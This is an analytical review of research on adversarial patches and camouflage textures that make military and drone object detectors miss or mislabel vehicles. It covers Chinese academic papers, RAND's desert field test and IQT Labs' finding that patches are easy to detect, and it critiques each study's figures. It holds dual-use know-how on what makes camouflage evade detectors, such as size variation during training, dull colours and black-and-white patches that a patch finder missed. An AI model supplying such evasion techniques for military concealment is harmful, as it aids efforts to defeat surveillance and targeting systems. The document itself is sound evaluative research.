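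For the toy, the researchers printed the textures on an office laser printer, cut them out and stuck them on. They explained that they lacked the funds and facilities for a real car. They took 144 phone photographs from eight directions, at three distances and in three settings. YOLOv5 still found the FCA toy in 65% of them, twice its rate in the simulator. A drone that films a truck for a minute gives its detector hundreds of chances, so a texture that fails in two pictures out of three may not hide the truck for long. The results for the other three detectors were much better for the attacker. (The paper's text swaps the toy-car figures for Faster R-CNN and SSD; those above come from its table.)

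### A jeep that a classifier calls a tractor

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers*, Duan, He and colleagues (2024) tried to make software recognise a jeep as a specific other object. They attacked classifiers, not detectors. Their method, Adv-Camou, appeared in the Chinese journal *Acta Electronica Sinica*. Members of the team worked at two PLA institutions, the Army Engineering University and the Army Military Transportation University, and at two other Chinese institutions.

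Adv-Camou also uses a 3D model and a renderer, but its loss falls as the probability of a chosen wrong label, such as "tractor" or "traffic light", rises. To improve transfer, the team attacked four classifiers at once and averaged their raw outputs before calculating the loss. A texture that fools four models is more likely to depend on features that a fifth also uses. The team set no limit on how strange the texture could look, arguing that people recognise a 3D object mainly by its outline.

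The researchers first tested the textures in a simulated city, in bright and dark conditions, on three classifiers they had not attacked. The tractor texture produced the label "tractor" in 49% to 87% of bright images and 16% to 77% of dark ones. The traffic-light texture succeeded in 6% to 58% of images. The researchers suggest that a jeep is easier to pass off as a tractor because both have prominent wheels.

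They then submitted 100 images of the jeep with the tractor texture to Clarifai, a commercial recognition service whose models they could not inspect. It labelled 42 of them "tractor" with high confidence. But Clarifai can give an image several labels, and the team didn't say whether it also labelled those images "car" or "jeep". They also didn't report how often it called an ordinary jeep a tractor. This result therefore shows that the texture could add a false label to an unfamiliar system's output, but not that the system stopped recognising the vehicle.

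For the physical test, the team put a 3D-printed jeep on a turntable and filmed it with a phone. Across five videos totalling about 2,100 frames, the Inception-v3 classifier labelled the jeep "tractor" in about 66% of frames, with a range of 58% to 72%. This was a white-box test because Inception-v3 was one of the four classifiers the team had used to compute the texture. The Clarifai images seem to have come from the simulator. Neither result shows how often a printed texture would fool an unfamiliar system through a real camera.

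Duan and colleagues wrote that the work could help to strengthen recognition systems and protect privacy. They did not mention military camouflage.

### Hiding from reconnaissance software and small drones

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) stated a military purpose in *Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method*, published in the journal *Missiles and Space Vehicles*. They worked at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops the Long March rockets. They argued that research on deceiving "intelligent reconnaissance" was urgent because such systems were already mature and widely used.

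Their main experiment used images from a Chinese contest in attacking and defending algorithms, which the National University of Defense Technology co-organised. The images covered 20 classes of target, including early-warning aircraft, amphibious assault ships, main battle tanks and howitzers. The team aimed to make a combination of two classifiers mistake all of them for civilian cars. It took its example images of civilian cars from a public Stanford University collection.

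The team added circular patterns to the images digitally. The strongest covered up to 60% of the image and changed pixel values by up to 60 levels. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy from 95.7% to 6%. The text puts the share of targets misclassified as cars at 38.2%, but the results table implies 42.5%. A pattern with the same limit on pixel changes that covered only 10% of the image reduced accuracy to 43%, but almost none of the targets were classified as cars. Causing some error was therefore much easier than getting the classifiers to label targets as cars, as the team wanted. The team had also used both classifiers to compute patterns, so the 6% doesn't show how well the patterns would work on an opponent's system.

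Yang and colleagues also tested small patterns, each covering less than 2% of the box around a ship, on a YOLOv5 detector, and its recall fell from 34% to 16%. The detector was already missing about two-thirds of the ships before the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how a competent naval detector would perform. The team printed none of its patterns and did not test random patterns for comparison.

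In the same paper, the team proposed adversarial training as a defence and added 1,200 attacked images to the classifiers' training data. They didn't compare classifiers trained with and without these images, so it's unclear whether the defence worked.

*An Adaptive Adversarial Patch-Generating Algorithm* (2023), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, proposes using patches to protect military ground units from small drones by blinding the drones' target detectors. It focuses on drones that fly below 1,000 m at less than 200 km/h and are hard to see on radar. Jamming the radio link or sending false GPS signals may not stop such a drone if it navigates by camera and finds targets with its own detector.

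The researchers noted that a small drone can carry only a limited computer, and reasoned that few detectors were both accurate and light enough to run on it. They chose YOLOv5 as the best candidate. Knowing the size of a drone's computer can therefore help an attacker guess which model it uses, though the guess is less useful if the drone's owner has retrained the model on different images.

The team collected 9,150 images of tanks, armoured vehicles and ships from Digital Combat Simulator, a combat flight simulator. They trained a network to choose the position, size and colours of a patch for each target. The patches reduced YOLOv5's mAP from 82% to 18%, and were more effective than Leuven-style patches of the same size. But the network designs a separate patch for each image, while a tank crew needs one pattern that stays on the tank. The researchers noticed that the patches looked surprisingly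 similar on different targets, so one pattern might work for many, but they didn't test this. They also expected that a physical patch would be much less effective because it has to be smoothed.

### From a missed target to a delayed attack

Yuwei Chen, in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022), considered what such patterns might do to a whole military operation. Chen worked at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment and presented the paper at a workshop of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The argument starts from the "kill chain", the steps an army takes to find and attack a target. Chen took the steps from American targeting doctrine and wrote the total time as a sum:

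T = T(find) + T(fix) + T(track) + T(target) + T(engage) + T(assess)

Militaries want AI to shorten several of these steps by sorting images and proposing targets. This gives them an advantage over slower opponents, but also makes them depend on models that an opponent can fool. Chen expected adversarial patterns to lengthen four steps: finding the target, fixing its location, choosing how to strike it ("target") and assessing the result. A military that uses these patterns could delay an opponent's attacks, but risks having its own delayed too. Chen also mentioned adversarial training, and predicted that militaries would be slower to adopt AI until they had more reliable models.

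The argument is strongest for the early steps, because no later step can begin if a detector misses an airfield. Chen also suggested that a pattern on a target could disrupt software that sets strike priorities or allocates aircraft. But these patterns work because they are computed to change a particular model's output. Although a wrong list of targets would lead to worse plans, Chen offered no experiment in which a pattern disrupted the planning itself.

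Chen ran a wargame in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial simulation, to show the possible consequences. The blue side used a reconnaissance drone to find the red side's airfield and sent F-35 fighters to bomb it.

| | No pattern on the airfield | Pattern on the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Aircraft lost by the attacker | 0 | 4 |
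| Length of the mission | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |
| Result | Airfield destroyed | Attack abandoned |

In the wargame, the pattern forced the drone to fly to within about 3 nautical miles of the airfield to identify it, and the defenders shot the drone down. Chen produced this effect by multiplying the chance of detection by a random number between 0.1 and 0.9, without running a detector on any images. The wargame shows how serious a detection failure could be, but it provides no evidence that a pattern would cause one.

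A year later, the same author turned to defence. Chen and Chu (2023), in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, wrote that retraining was an endless task that took a lot of time and resources. They proposed combining three sensors that an aircraft may already carry (a normal camera, an infrared camera and imaging radar) instead of changing the models. Each sensor's software estimates the probability that a target is present, and the program calculates a weighted average:

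P = α·P(optical) + β·P(infrared) + γ·P(radar)

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the weather, so radar counts for more under thick cloud. If the weighted average, P, reaches 45%, a person checks the images. In one simulated mission, the three estimates were 41%, 39% and 55%, with weights of 0.256, 0.363 and 0.381. P was 45.6%, so a person checked the images.

Over ten missions, the combination found the target nine times, radar alone eight times, infrared six and the normal camera five. This advantage depends heavily on the threshold. With the same data and a threshold of 47%, the combination would have found the target four times, radar seven and each camera five. Chen and Chu also assumed the attack's effect on each sensor, and every mission had a real target, so they couldn't count false alarms. TNO provided better evidence for using several sensors when it found that a pattern computed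 for one type of camera had much less effect on another.

### What the papers took from abroad

All these researchers drew on foreign work, including studies with military sponsors.

| Paper | Some of the foreign work it used or cited |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Leuven's use of the box confidence; CAMOU as a rival method; the CARLA simulator |
| Duan and colleagues | Athalye's averaging over many conditions; patches by Brown and Eykholt for comparison |
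| Yang and colleagues | The Leuven patch; TNO's hidden aircraft; Aurdal's disguised naval vessels; Stanford's car images |
| *An Adaptive Adversarial Patch-Generating Algorithm* | The Leuven method for comparison; Athalye, Brown and Eykholt |
| Chen | TNO's paper; CAMOU; American targeting doctrine |
| Chen and Chu | Work by den Hollander, a member of the TNO team |

The connection is clearest in the paper by Yang and colleagues, who cited work by TNO and Aurdal as examples of hiding valuable military aircraft and ships from drones with reconnaissance software. European defence research on camouflage had therefore reached a Chinese rocket institute that was working on the same problem with its own images. Chen noted that the US Army Research Laboratory had taken part in the CAMOU project and saw the project as a challenge for future military satellites. These citations show that the researchers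 knew the foreign work, but not how long they would have taken to develop similar methods without it.

Other laboratories have also used the Chinese military institute's work. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with five earlier ones, including FCA. Most of the team worked at Sun Yat-sen University and other institutions in China, and one member was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The comparison also shows how quickly FCA's results have been overtaken.

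### How well newer textures transfer

Liang and colleagues found a weakness in the usual way of computing a whole-vehicle texture. A distant car covers few pixels, so each picture adjusts only scattered points on its surface. Their program copies each adjustment to nearby points, which keeps the pattern more even.

The other weakness is that different views can call for opposite changes. Suppose a texture has only two adjustable values. The front view calls for a change of g₁ = (1, 0), and the side view for g₂ = (−0.5, 1). In a simple average, (0.25, 0.5), the side view cancels half of the first change. The researchers begin with the view in which the attack is doing worst, here the front, and remove from the other view whatever overlaps with it or opposes it:

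g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / ‖g₁‖²)·g₁

This gives g₂′ = (0, 1), and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5). The side view no longer undoes what the front view needs.

The team computed their texture on YOLOv3 and tested it on five other detectors in CARLA. The figures are average precision for the car, in per cent. RAUCA, from 2024, was the strongest earlier method overall.

| Detector | Ordinary car | FCA | RAUCA | Liang and colleagues |
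|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 90 | 53 | 13 | 2 |
| YOLOX | 95 | 73 | 31 | 23 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96 | 68 | 23 | 15 |
| Mask R-CNN | 98 | 71 | 34 | 28 |
| DETR | 98 | 57 | 14 | 6 |
| PVT | 90 | 55 | 35 | 28 |

On the five unfamiliar detectors, the mean was 95% for the ordinary car, 65% with FCA and 20% with the new texture. DETR and PVT use transformers, a different design from YOLO's, so the new texture's effect isn't limited to detectors like the original. FCA did much worse here than in its own paper, where Faster R-CNN found the car in only 34% of pictures. The two studies used different measures and test pictures, which may explain some of the gap, but a texture may also do worse in other tests than in its designers' own.

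The camera's height made a large difference. At ground level, YOLOv3's average precision was 93% with FCA and 13% with the new texture. From 60 degrees above the horizon, it was 3% and 0%. Liang and colleagues explain that a low camera captures the tyres, which have no camouflage and help the detector recognise a car. Similarly, Duan and colleagues had found that their jeep generally fooled classifiers more often when obstacles hid parts of it, possibly because the obstacles covered features such as the wheels.

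The textures might be less effective against drones than these results suggest. YOLOv3 detected even the ordinary car poorly from 60 degrees, with an average precision of 45%. It had been trained on COCO's everyday photographs, in which few cars appear from above. An army would probably train a drone's detector on overhead images.

The six detectors differed in design but had all been trained on the same images, from the COCO dataset. The Xi'an team's patches, computed on YOLOv5, also reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75% to 23%, which the researchers attributed to the shared training images. The German mosaics of 2026 also transferred between detectors that shared training images. Clarifai was the only system in the Chinese tests whose design and training data were both unknown to the attackers.

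Liang and colleagues also printed their texture for a 1:24 scale model of an Audi. The printed texture was less effective than the simulated one, especially when the camera was low. None of the Chinese teams reported a test on a full-size vehicle.

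## RAND's desert test of printed patches

RAND Corporation researchers put printed patches on a full-size Jeep in the California desert and filmed it from a drone. Zhang and colleagues published the results in December 2022, along with tests on attacker knowledge, radar and intercepted speech. They concluded that patterns designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply.

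All the tests share one scenario, in which an army looks for an enemy's most valuable vehicle using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio messages. Software searches the recordings, people check what it finds, and the enemy wants the software to miss the vehicle. The team assumed that the enemy had to change something physical, such as the vehicle's surface, because an intruder in the army's network could do far more damage in other ways than by altering pixels.

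### Five attackers and one classifier

To find out how much secrecy protects a model, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. It labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it:

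x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the picture, L is the error, and ε is the size of the shift. Attackers who didn't have the classifier had to use a substitute.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The classifier itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so the classifier was of little use in any of these cases. An attacker with white-box access lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, and one with neither the data nor the design lowered it by 55. This fits poorly with one of the team's main findings, that "high knowledge requirements" make such attacks difficult. The team concedes in a footnote that knowing the details gave the attacker only a minor advantage.

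The black-box attack may have been unusually easy. The team suspected that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's substitute classifier closely resembled the original. The attacker's guess about the original's design was also only slightly wrong. According to the main text, the attacker assumed 32 hidden layers instead of 64, but a footnote describes the classifier as having only three layers, so the numbers may refer to its width. Blurring the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different camera raised accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%. All the attacks were digital and could alter every pixel, so they provide little evidence about printed patterns.

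The team also tried two defences. One was to keep spare models. The army splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part, and replaces the model in use if an enemy steals it, which leaves the enemy with only a black-box attack. But a model trained on a third of the data scored 10% to 12% under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a model trained on all of it. Replacing a stolen model would therefore gain the army two to four points over the 8% it would otherwise get. If nobody stole the model, splitting the data would have lost the army six to eight points.

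The other defence shuffled the pixels of every picture in a secret way before the classifier processed it. Zhang and colleagues say this made attacks much less effective, but they give no figure. Shuffling also reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy by 20%, because it breaks up the patterns in neighbouring pixels that this type of network uses to recognise objects.

### A Jeep filmed from 400 feet

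*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the field test in more detail. A drone photographer followed the Jeep around a property in Kern County and recorded 22 videos, with most of the footage taken from the maximum height of 400 feet. The team fixed a printed patch 4 feet square to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route.

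The RAND report covers three detectors, all versions of Faster R-CNN the team had retrained on overhead images. One used satellite images from the xView collection, in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. Another used aerial photographs of cars at 15 cm per pixel, and the third used RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. Hartnett and colleagues include a fourth version without this retraining, which scored zero on overhead images even with no patch.

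The team had full access to the detectors. They used a method by Lee and Kolter that adjusts a patch to maximize the detector's total error. They first pasted the patches onto stored images. Each cell below gives mAP, then average recall.

| Square pasted on the image | Satellite detector | Aerial detector | Humvee detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Small, random | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
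| Small, computed | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Large, random | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Large, computed | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

In the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues write that the digital patches cut detection rates "to nearly zero" on all three detectors, but they measured this by mean average precision (mAP), not recall. The Humvee detector's mAP fell to 0.02 while its recall barely changed, so it was still drawing boxes around most of the Humvees. The patch probably lowered its mAP by adding false boxes, although this recall counts up to 100 boxes per image, so some of the boxes on Humvees may have had low scores. Only the aerial detector gives strong evidence of hiding, and there a large random square caused part of the loss by covering things up. The satellite detector was poor even without a patch, with an mAP of 0.05 compared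 with 0.28 for the winner of the xView contest.

The two publications give different results for the desert test. According to the RAND report, at 100 feet the patches made two of the detectors register the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly 100 feet they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and say they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

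The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. Hartnett and colleagues looked for false boxes inside the patch and for objects around it that the detector missed, and one Jeep marked with two boxes is neither. But they also found no apparent effect in their example frames. Neither publication counts the frames in which a patch had an effect, so the limit of 100 feet is an impression from looking at the footage. Neither describes a Jeep disappearing from the detector's output; an operator would have seen two boxes on it instead of one.

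### Why the pattern got lost

The team checked whether they had made a mistake. They photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, and the satellite detector drew many false boxes on them but none on a blank white wall, so printing hadn't destroyed the pattern. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the unfamiliar background wasn't the problem either. When they photographed the Jeep with several patches on it, the false boxes disappeared, which suggested that size and lighting were the cause.

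Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much detail a camera loses from above:

ρ = R·g / s

R is the number of dots across the pattern, s is the pattern's width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. ρ is the number of dots that fall within one pixel, where they blur together. RAND's smaller pattern had 160 dots across, on a sheet 1.22 m wide, so a pixel could cover no more than 7.6 mm if all the dots were to stay separate. In the satellite images, each pixel covers 30 cm, so ρ is 39 and the whole sheet is about four pixels wide. Doubling the camera's height doubles ρ.

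Hartnett and colleagues also point out that their 160-pixel-wide patch would span 48 m of ground in the satellite images, so they had in effect designed a patch 48 m wide and printed it about 40 times too small. In their example, shrinking a digital patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely. A drone that climbs from 100 to 112 feet shrinks everything in its pictures by about as much.

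This fragility was partly due to how the team made the patches. The Lee–Kolter attack includes Athalye's averaging over random changes, but the team used it for only one of their eight patches. For that patch, they varied the size between half and double, and saw no improvement. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that using the full method might have helped. They also note that their patches tended to attract false boxes, so it made little sense to put one on a vehicle they wanted to hide. The desert test weakens TNO's assumption that a printed sheet would work about as well as a digital one, but RAND didn't test a patch designed, like TNO's, to lower the target's own score.

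Zhang and colleagues were interested in high-altitude surveillance. Their drone flew at 400 feet, but they estimate that to work against an aircraft at 25,000 feet, about 250 km from its target, a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. That would be too large for a moving vehicle. They also suggest that an army analyse each image at several sizes, with a separate model for each, because a patch that works at one size will probably fail at the others.

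### One frame in a hundred

In the RAND report, Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent patch would fail against video. If a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera recorded 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. They think a clever program could follow the vehicle from these detections.

A footnote says that this assumes errors are uncorrelated, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The average of one detection per 100 frames is correct without this assumption. But the assumption determines how the detections are spread out, and so how long a vehicle can expect to stay hidden. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n frames is

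1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose instead that the detections come in one-second bursts, perhaps when the vehicle turns and sunlight washes out the pattern. Each burst contains 30 detections, so keeping the same average allows only one burst every 100 seconds. The table compares the two cases, assuming the bursts start at random times.

| Time under observation | Chance of detection, independent frames | Chance of detection, one-second bursts |
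|---|---|---|
| 3.3 seconds | 63% | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 95% | 10% |
| 1 minute | Almost 100% | 46% |
| 5 minutes | Almost 100% | 95% |

A vehicle that has to cross a gap in ten seconds is almost certain to be found in one case and will probably get across in the other. At the extreme, the patch might work perfectly from 99 directions out of 100 and fail from the last. A drone watching from one of those 99 directions could then look for an hour without finding the vehicle.

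Real misses are probably correlated. Shrestha and colleagues found that one pattern, in simulated views from almost directly overhead, succeeded 69% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 m and 4% from 50 to 63 m. A drone's height changes little between frames, so the pattern should tend to succeed or fail in neighbouring frames alike. The researchers also treated repeated views of one parked vehicle as related when they calculated their margins of error.

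Correlation between frames can also hurt the vehicle. Many programs ignore a box that appears in only one frame, because it may be a false alarm. If a program requires two detections in a row and the frames are independent, it would take an average of five and a half minutes to find the vehicle. A one-second burst of detections would meet that requirement at once and give the program 30 positions from which to start a track. RAND's 3.3 seconds is therefore a fair estimate for a system that acts on every box and has plenty of time to watch. For other systems, the time depends on how the misses cluster, which the team didn't measure.

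### Radar reflectors and distorted speech

A printed pattern does not affect a radar image, so the team also looked for ways to hide a vehicle from imaging radar. They considered corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

The team trained a detector on real radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which another developer had pasted into larger scenes. The team then added simulated reflectors.

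| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining removed almost the whole effect. Zhang and colleagues note that bright spots usually indicate man-made objects, so a reflector might prompt the army to send a camera for a closer look. The retraining result is limited because the reflectors were in the same position on every vehicle. The team didn't report how well the retrained detector worked on vehicles with reflectors elsewhere or with none. They expected that larger reflectors could cover a vehicle completely, but didn't test this. A radio transmitter that inserts false signals into a radar image could fool people as well as software, but they left this to specialists.

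In the speech test, the army's software had to identify speakers in intercepted Mandarin recordings. It was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% after a computed attack that people can't hear. Ordinary static reduced accuracy to 56%, and a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the computed attack, which its inventors designed to fool transcription software. Still, it is the report's only direct evidence for the team's claim that cheaper, cruder methods often work better. Hartnett and colleagues say they didn't compare their patches with simple camouflage.

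### The case for combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues see combined sensors as a strong defence, because the enemy would have to fool all of them at once. The benefit depends on how the army combines the results. Suppose camera, radar and radio software each find a target 90% of the time, independently, and the system reports a target when at least two agree. The system will then find 97% of targets. If a patch blinds the camera, the other two must both succeed, and the system will find only 81%. If it instead reported anything that a single sensor found, it would still find 99% with the camera blinded, but with more false alarms.

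Sensors can also fail together. The team's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and by RAND's account two of the three sensors failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

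The team therefore recommends a program that keeps a record of every object and matches each new detection to it, even when the sensors identify the object differently, but they didn't build or test one. Combining sensors should still help against a printed pattern, which has no obvious way to affect radar. But this requires several sensors covering the same place, and a cheap attack drone may carry only a camera.

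### Drones that come closer

The desert test is a poor guide to drones that attack their target, because they have to come within 100 feet of it. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers those last 100 feet in about 1.1 seconds, or 33 frames. Even if detection in each frame were independent of the others, a patch that hides the vehicle in 99% of frames would have a 72% chance of keeping it hidden in all 33. RAND's argument about video is therefore much weaker at close range. But the pattern is too small to work earlier in the approach, when the vehicle is in clear view, so the drone's software or pilot may already have chosen the target. A patch would be most useful against a drone that first finds the vehicle at close range, or one whose software must keep recognising it until impact.

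The 100-foot limit applies to a 4-foot sheet and mostly 1080p video. A sharper camera or a zoom lens would capture the pattern from farther away, which could make the patch work beyond that distance. To counter this, RAND suggests that the drone's owner could shrink the image before analysing it, but this would also make small vehicles harder to find.

### Patterns from 2024 to 2026

RAND used one attack method and one family of detectors, and newer patterns might do better. In *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Kong, Liang and Ren (2024) used an image generator to make roof patches in the colours of their surroundings, such as desert sand. They report that in digital tests these patches came within two points of mAP of a brightly coloured patch. That is a much smaller loss from dull colours than TNO found in 2020. They also report that the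 patches did better than an ordinary patch in certain physical scenes.

Shrestha and colleagues, at universities in Thailand and Australia, investigated how much the limits of printing weaken a pattern. They printed 216 colours, scanned them and found them on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then computed patterns for a flat panel on the vehicle, using only printable colours and the level of detail visible from above. They tested these patterns in a simulated city on detectors and on segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

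Patterns in measured ink colours worked better than patterns in idealised colours on three of six ordinary segmentation models, and worse on some other models. The full set of limits had a larger effect than ink colour alone. With a decal 1.2 m wide, about the size of RAND's sheet, the limits cut success on one segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%.

They compared every result with that of an ordinary decal of the same size. After they subtracted the decal's effect, no computed pattern made a detector miss more than an additional 2.6% of the vehicles it had found before, even when they had full access to the detector. In one case, the computed pattern made the detector miss 5.3% of vehicles and the ordinary decal made it miss 4.9%. RAND didn't make this comparison in the desert, but it had no clear successes there, so there was little to compare.

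Shrestha and colleagues also found one reason patches look more impressive in pictures than in use. They computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, and every decal worked on its own image, removing an average of 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A single decal that had to work on every vehicle and from every height removed 3%. The 3% figure is the relevant one because a real vehicle carries one pattern and is seen in many images.

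Finally, they printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. With no successes in n attempts, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, this is 13.3%. The simulated rate for similar views was 12.1%, so the test can't show that printing made the pattern worse. The only success was at a distance shorter than the simulated range, which agrees with RAND's observation about height. The team warns against using the result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors. It also cites an experiment by Du and colleagues, who put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack carried over from the computer to the physical world.

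The strongest recent claim for camouflage against drones comes from *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which computed a clothing pattern in military colours with random changes in pose, light, direction and size. In digital tests, Faster R-CNN missed 93% of the people wearing it, and YOLOv8 missed 66%. Without the changes in size, the figure for Faster R-CNN fell to 59%. This supports the suspicion that RAND's patches were less effective because they were computed almost entirely at a fixed size.

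Yan and colleagues also printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer outdoors from a drone. They report that it stayed effective as the distance and angle changed, but don't state the drone's height or mention a comparison with ordinary clothes. They had designed the pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, and the largest simulated person was one and a half times the size of the smallest. A drone that approaches low and close typically has this view. RAND's drone looked down on a roof, so the same pattern could work in Yan's test and fail in RAND's.

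### The decoys that RAND left out

RAND studied only hiding from detection because its time and resources were limited and its sponsor preferred that focus. In RAND's scenario, an enemy could instead use decoys to flood the army with false detections. Zhang and colleagues argue that each decoy would also give the army a new example for retraining.

The omission matters because the digital patches produced false boxes more reliably than any other effect, even on the detector that still found the Humvee. The printed patches produced false boxes in close-up phone photographs but not in the drone footage, so a decoy made this way would face the same limits of size and distance as a patch meant to hide something.

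## The IQT Labs finding that patches are easy to spot

A patch that fools one detector can still reveal the vehicle it covers, because an opponent can train a second model to detect the patch. Adam Van Etten tested this idea in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) at IQT Labs, the research arm of In-Q-Tel, an investor backed by US intelligence agencies. Most of his patches were easier to detect than the vehicles they covered.

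### Ten patches from Leuven and TNO

Van Etten began with ten patches from the Leuven and TNO papers. He pasted them onto 1,667 satellite image tiles, varying their size and position at random, as he explains in a blog post, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. He then trained a version of YOLO for overhead images to find them. On 1,029 other images, this patch finder had an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

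F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that finds half the objects and is right in 60% of its detections scores 0.55.

This test was easy because the finder had been trained on all ten patches, and pasting them in digitally avoided the blurring that RAND found in the desert. However, a patch too blurred for the finder to spot would probably not fool the detector either.

### Twenty-four patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans

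For the main experiment, Van Etten used VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs taken from many heights and angles. He trained a detector on four types of vehicle. Without patches, its F1 score was 0.72 for cars, 0.59 for buses, 0.46 for vans and 0.43 for trucks, and averaged 0.55.

He computed 24 patches with a modified version of the Leuven code. Most aimed to hide vehicles, and a few aimed to change their class, for example from car to truck. He made nearly all of them translucent, hoping that this would make the patches themselves harder to notice. Each pixel became

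α·(patch) + (1 − α)·(original image)

so α = 1 gives an opaque patch and α = 0 an invisible one. He trained a new patch finder on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24. The table gives the averages and a selection of patches. Size is the patch's share of the vehicle's area.

| Patch | Size | α | Vehicle F1 | Patch F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.55 | – |
| Mean of all 24 | – | – | 0.38 | 0.68 |
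| Faint, aimed at the class | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Nearly opaque, labelled grey | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Opaque, coloured | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Opaque, black and white | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Smaller, black and white | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The detector's scores for vehicles with patches ranged from 0.25 to 0.49. Van Etten averaged them over the four vehicle types, so the results don't show whether trucks were easier to hide than cars. The patch finder scored higher on 20 of the 24 patches than the detector did on the vehicles carrying them. The abstract describes patches as 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide, but that figure compares the patches' score of 0.68 with the 0.55 for vehicles without patches. The patches' score was 79% higher than the 0.38 for vehicles with patches.

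The comparison somewhat favours the patch finder, a generic detector that only had to recognise a patch. The vehicle detector had to tell a van from a truck, and a wrong class counted as an error even if the box was in the right place. Some of the vehicles counted as failures may therefore have been detected but assigned to the wrong class.

Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but Van Etten concludes that they were worse overall because they were easier to find. To measure this, he scored each patch by the higher of its two F1 values. He reports a correlation of −0.83 between this score and size, which would mean larger patches were harder to find. The values in his tables give a correlation of about +0.45, or +0.81 without the two black-and-white patches, so he seems to be right about size but to have reported the correlation with the wrong sign.

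The two black-and-white patches are exceptions to Van Etten's finding that patches are easy to spot. The finder missed nearly all copies of both, and one of them hid vehicles better than any other patch. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the coloured patches in the finder's training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten training patches are also labelled grey, and the finder scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four other grey patches it had not seen.

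### How a patch can mark a truck

A patch computed to hide a truck often has strong colours and contrasts that are rare on real vehicles, so a second model can learn to recognise it. This may be easier than recognising trucks, because trucks come in many shapes and an army would probably print the same patch many times. Since the patch is on the truck, locating the patch also locates the truck.

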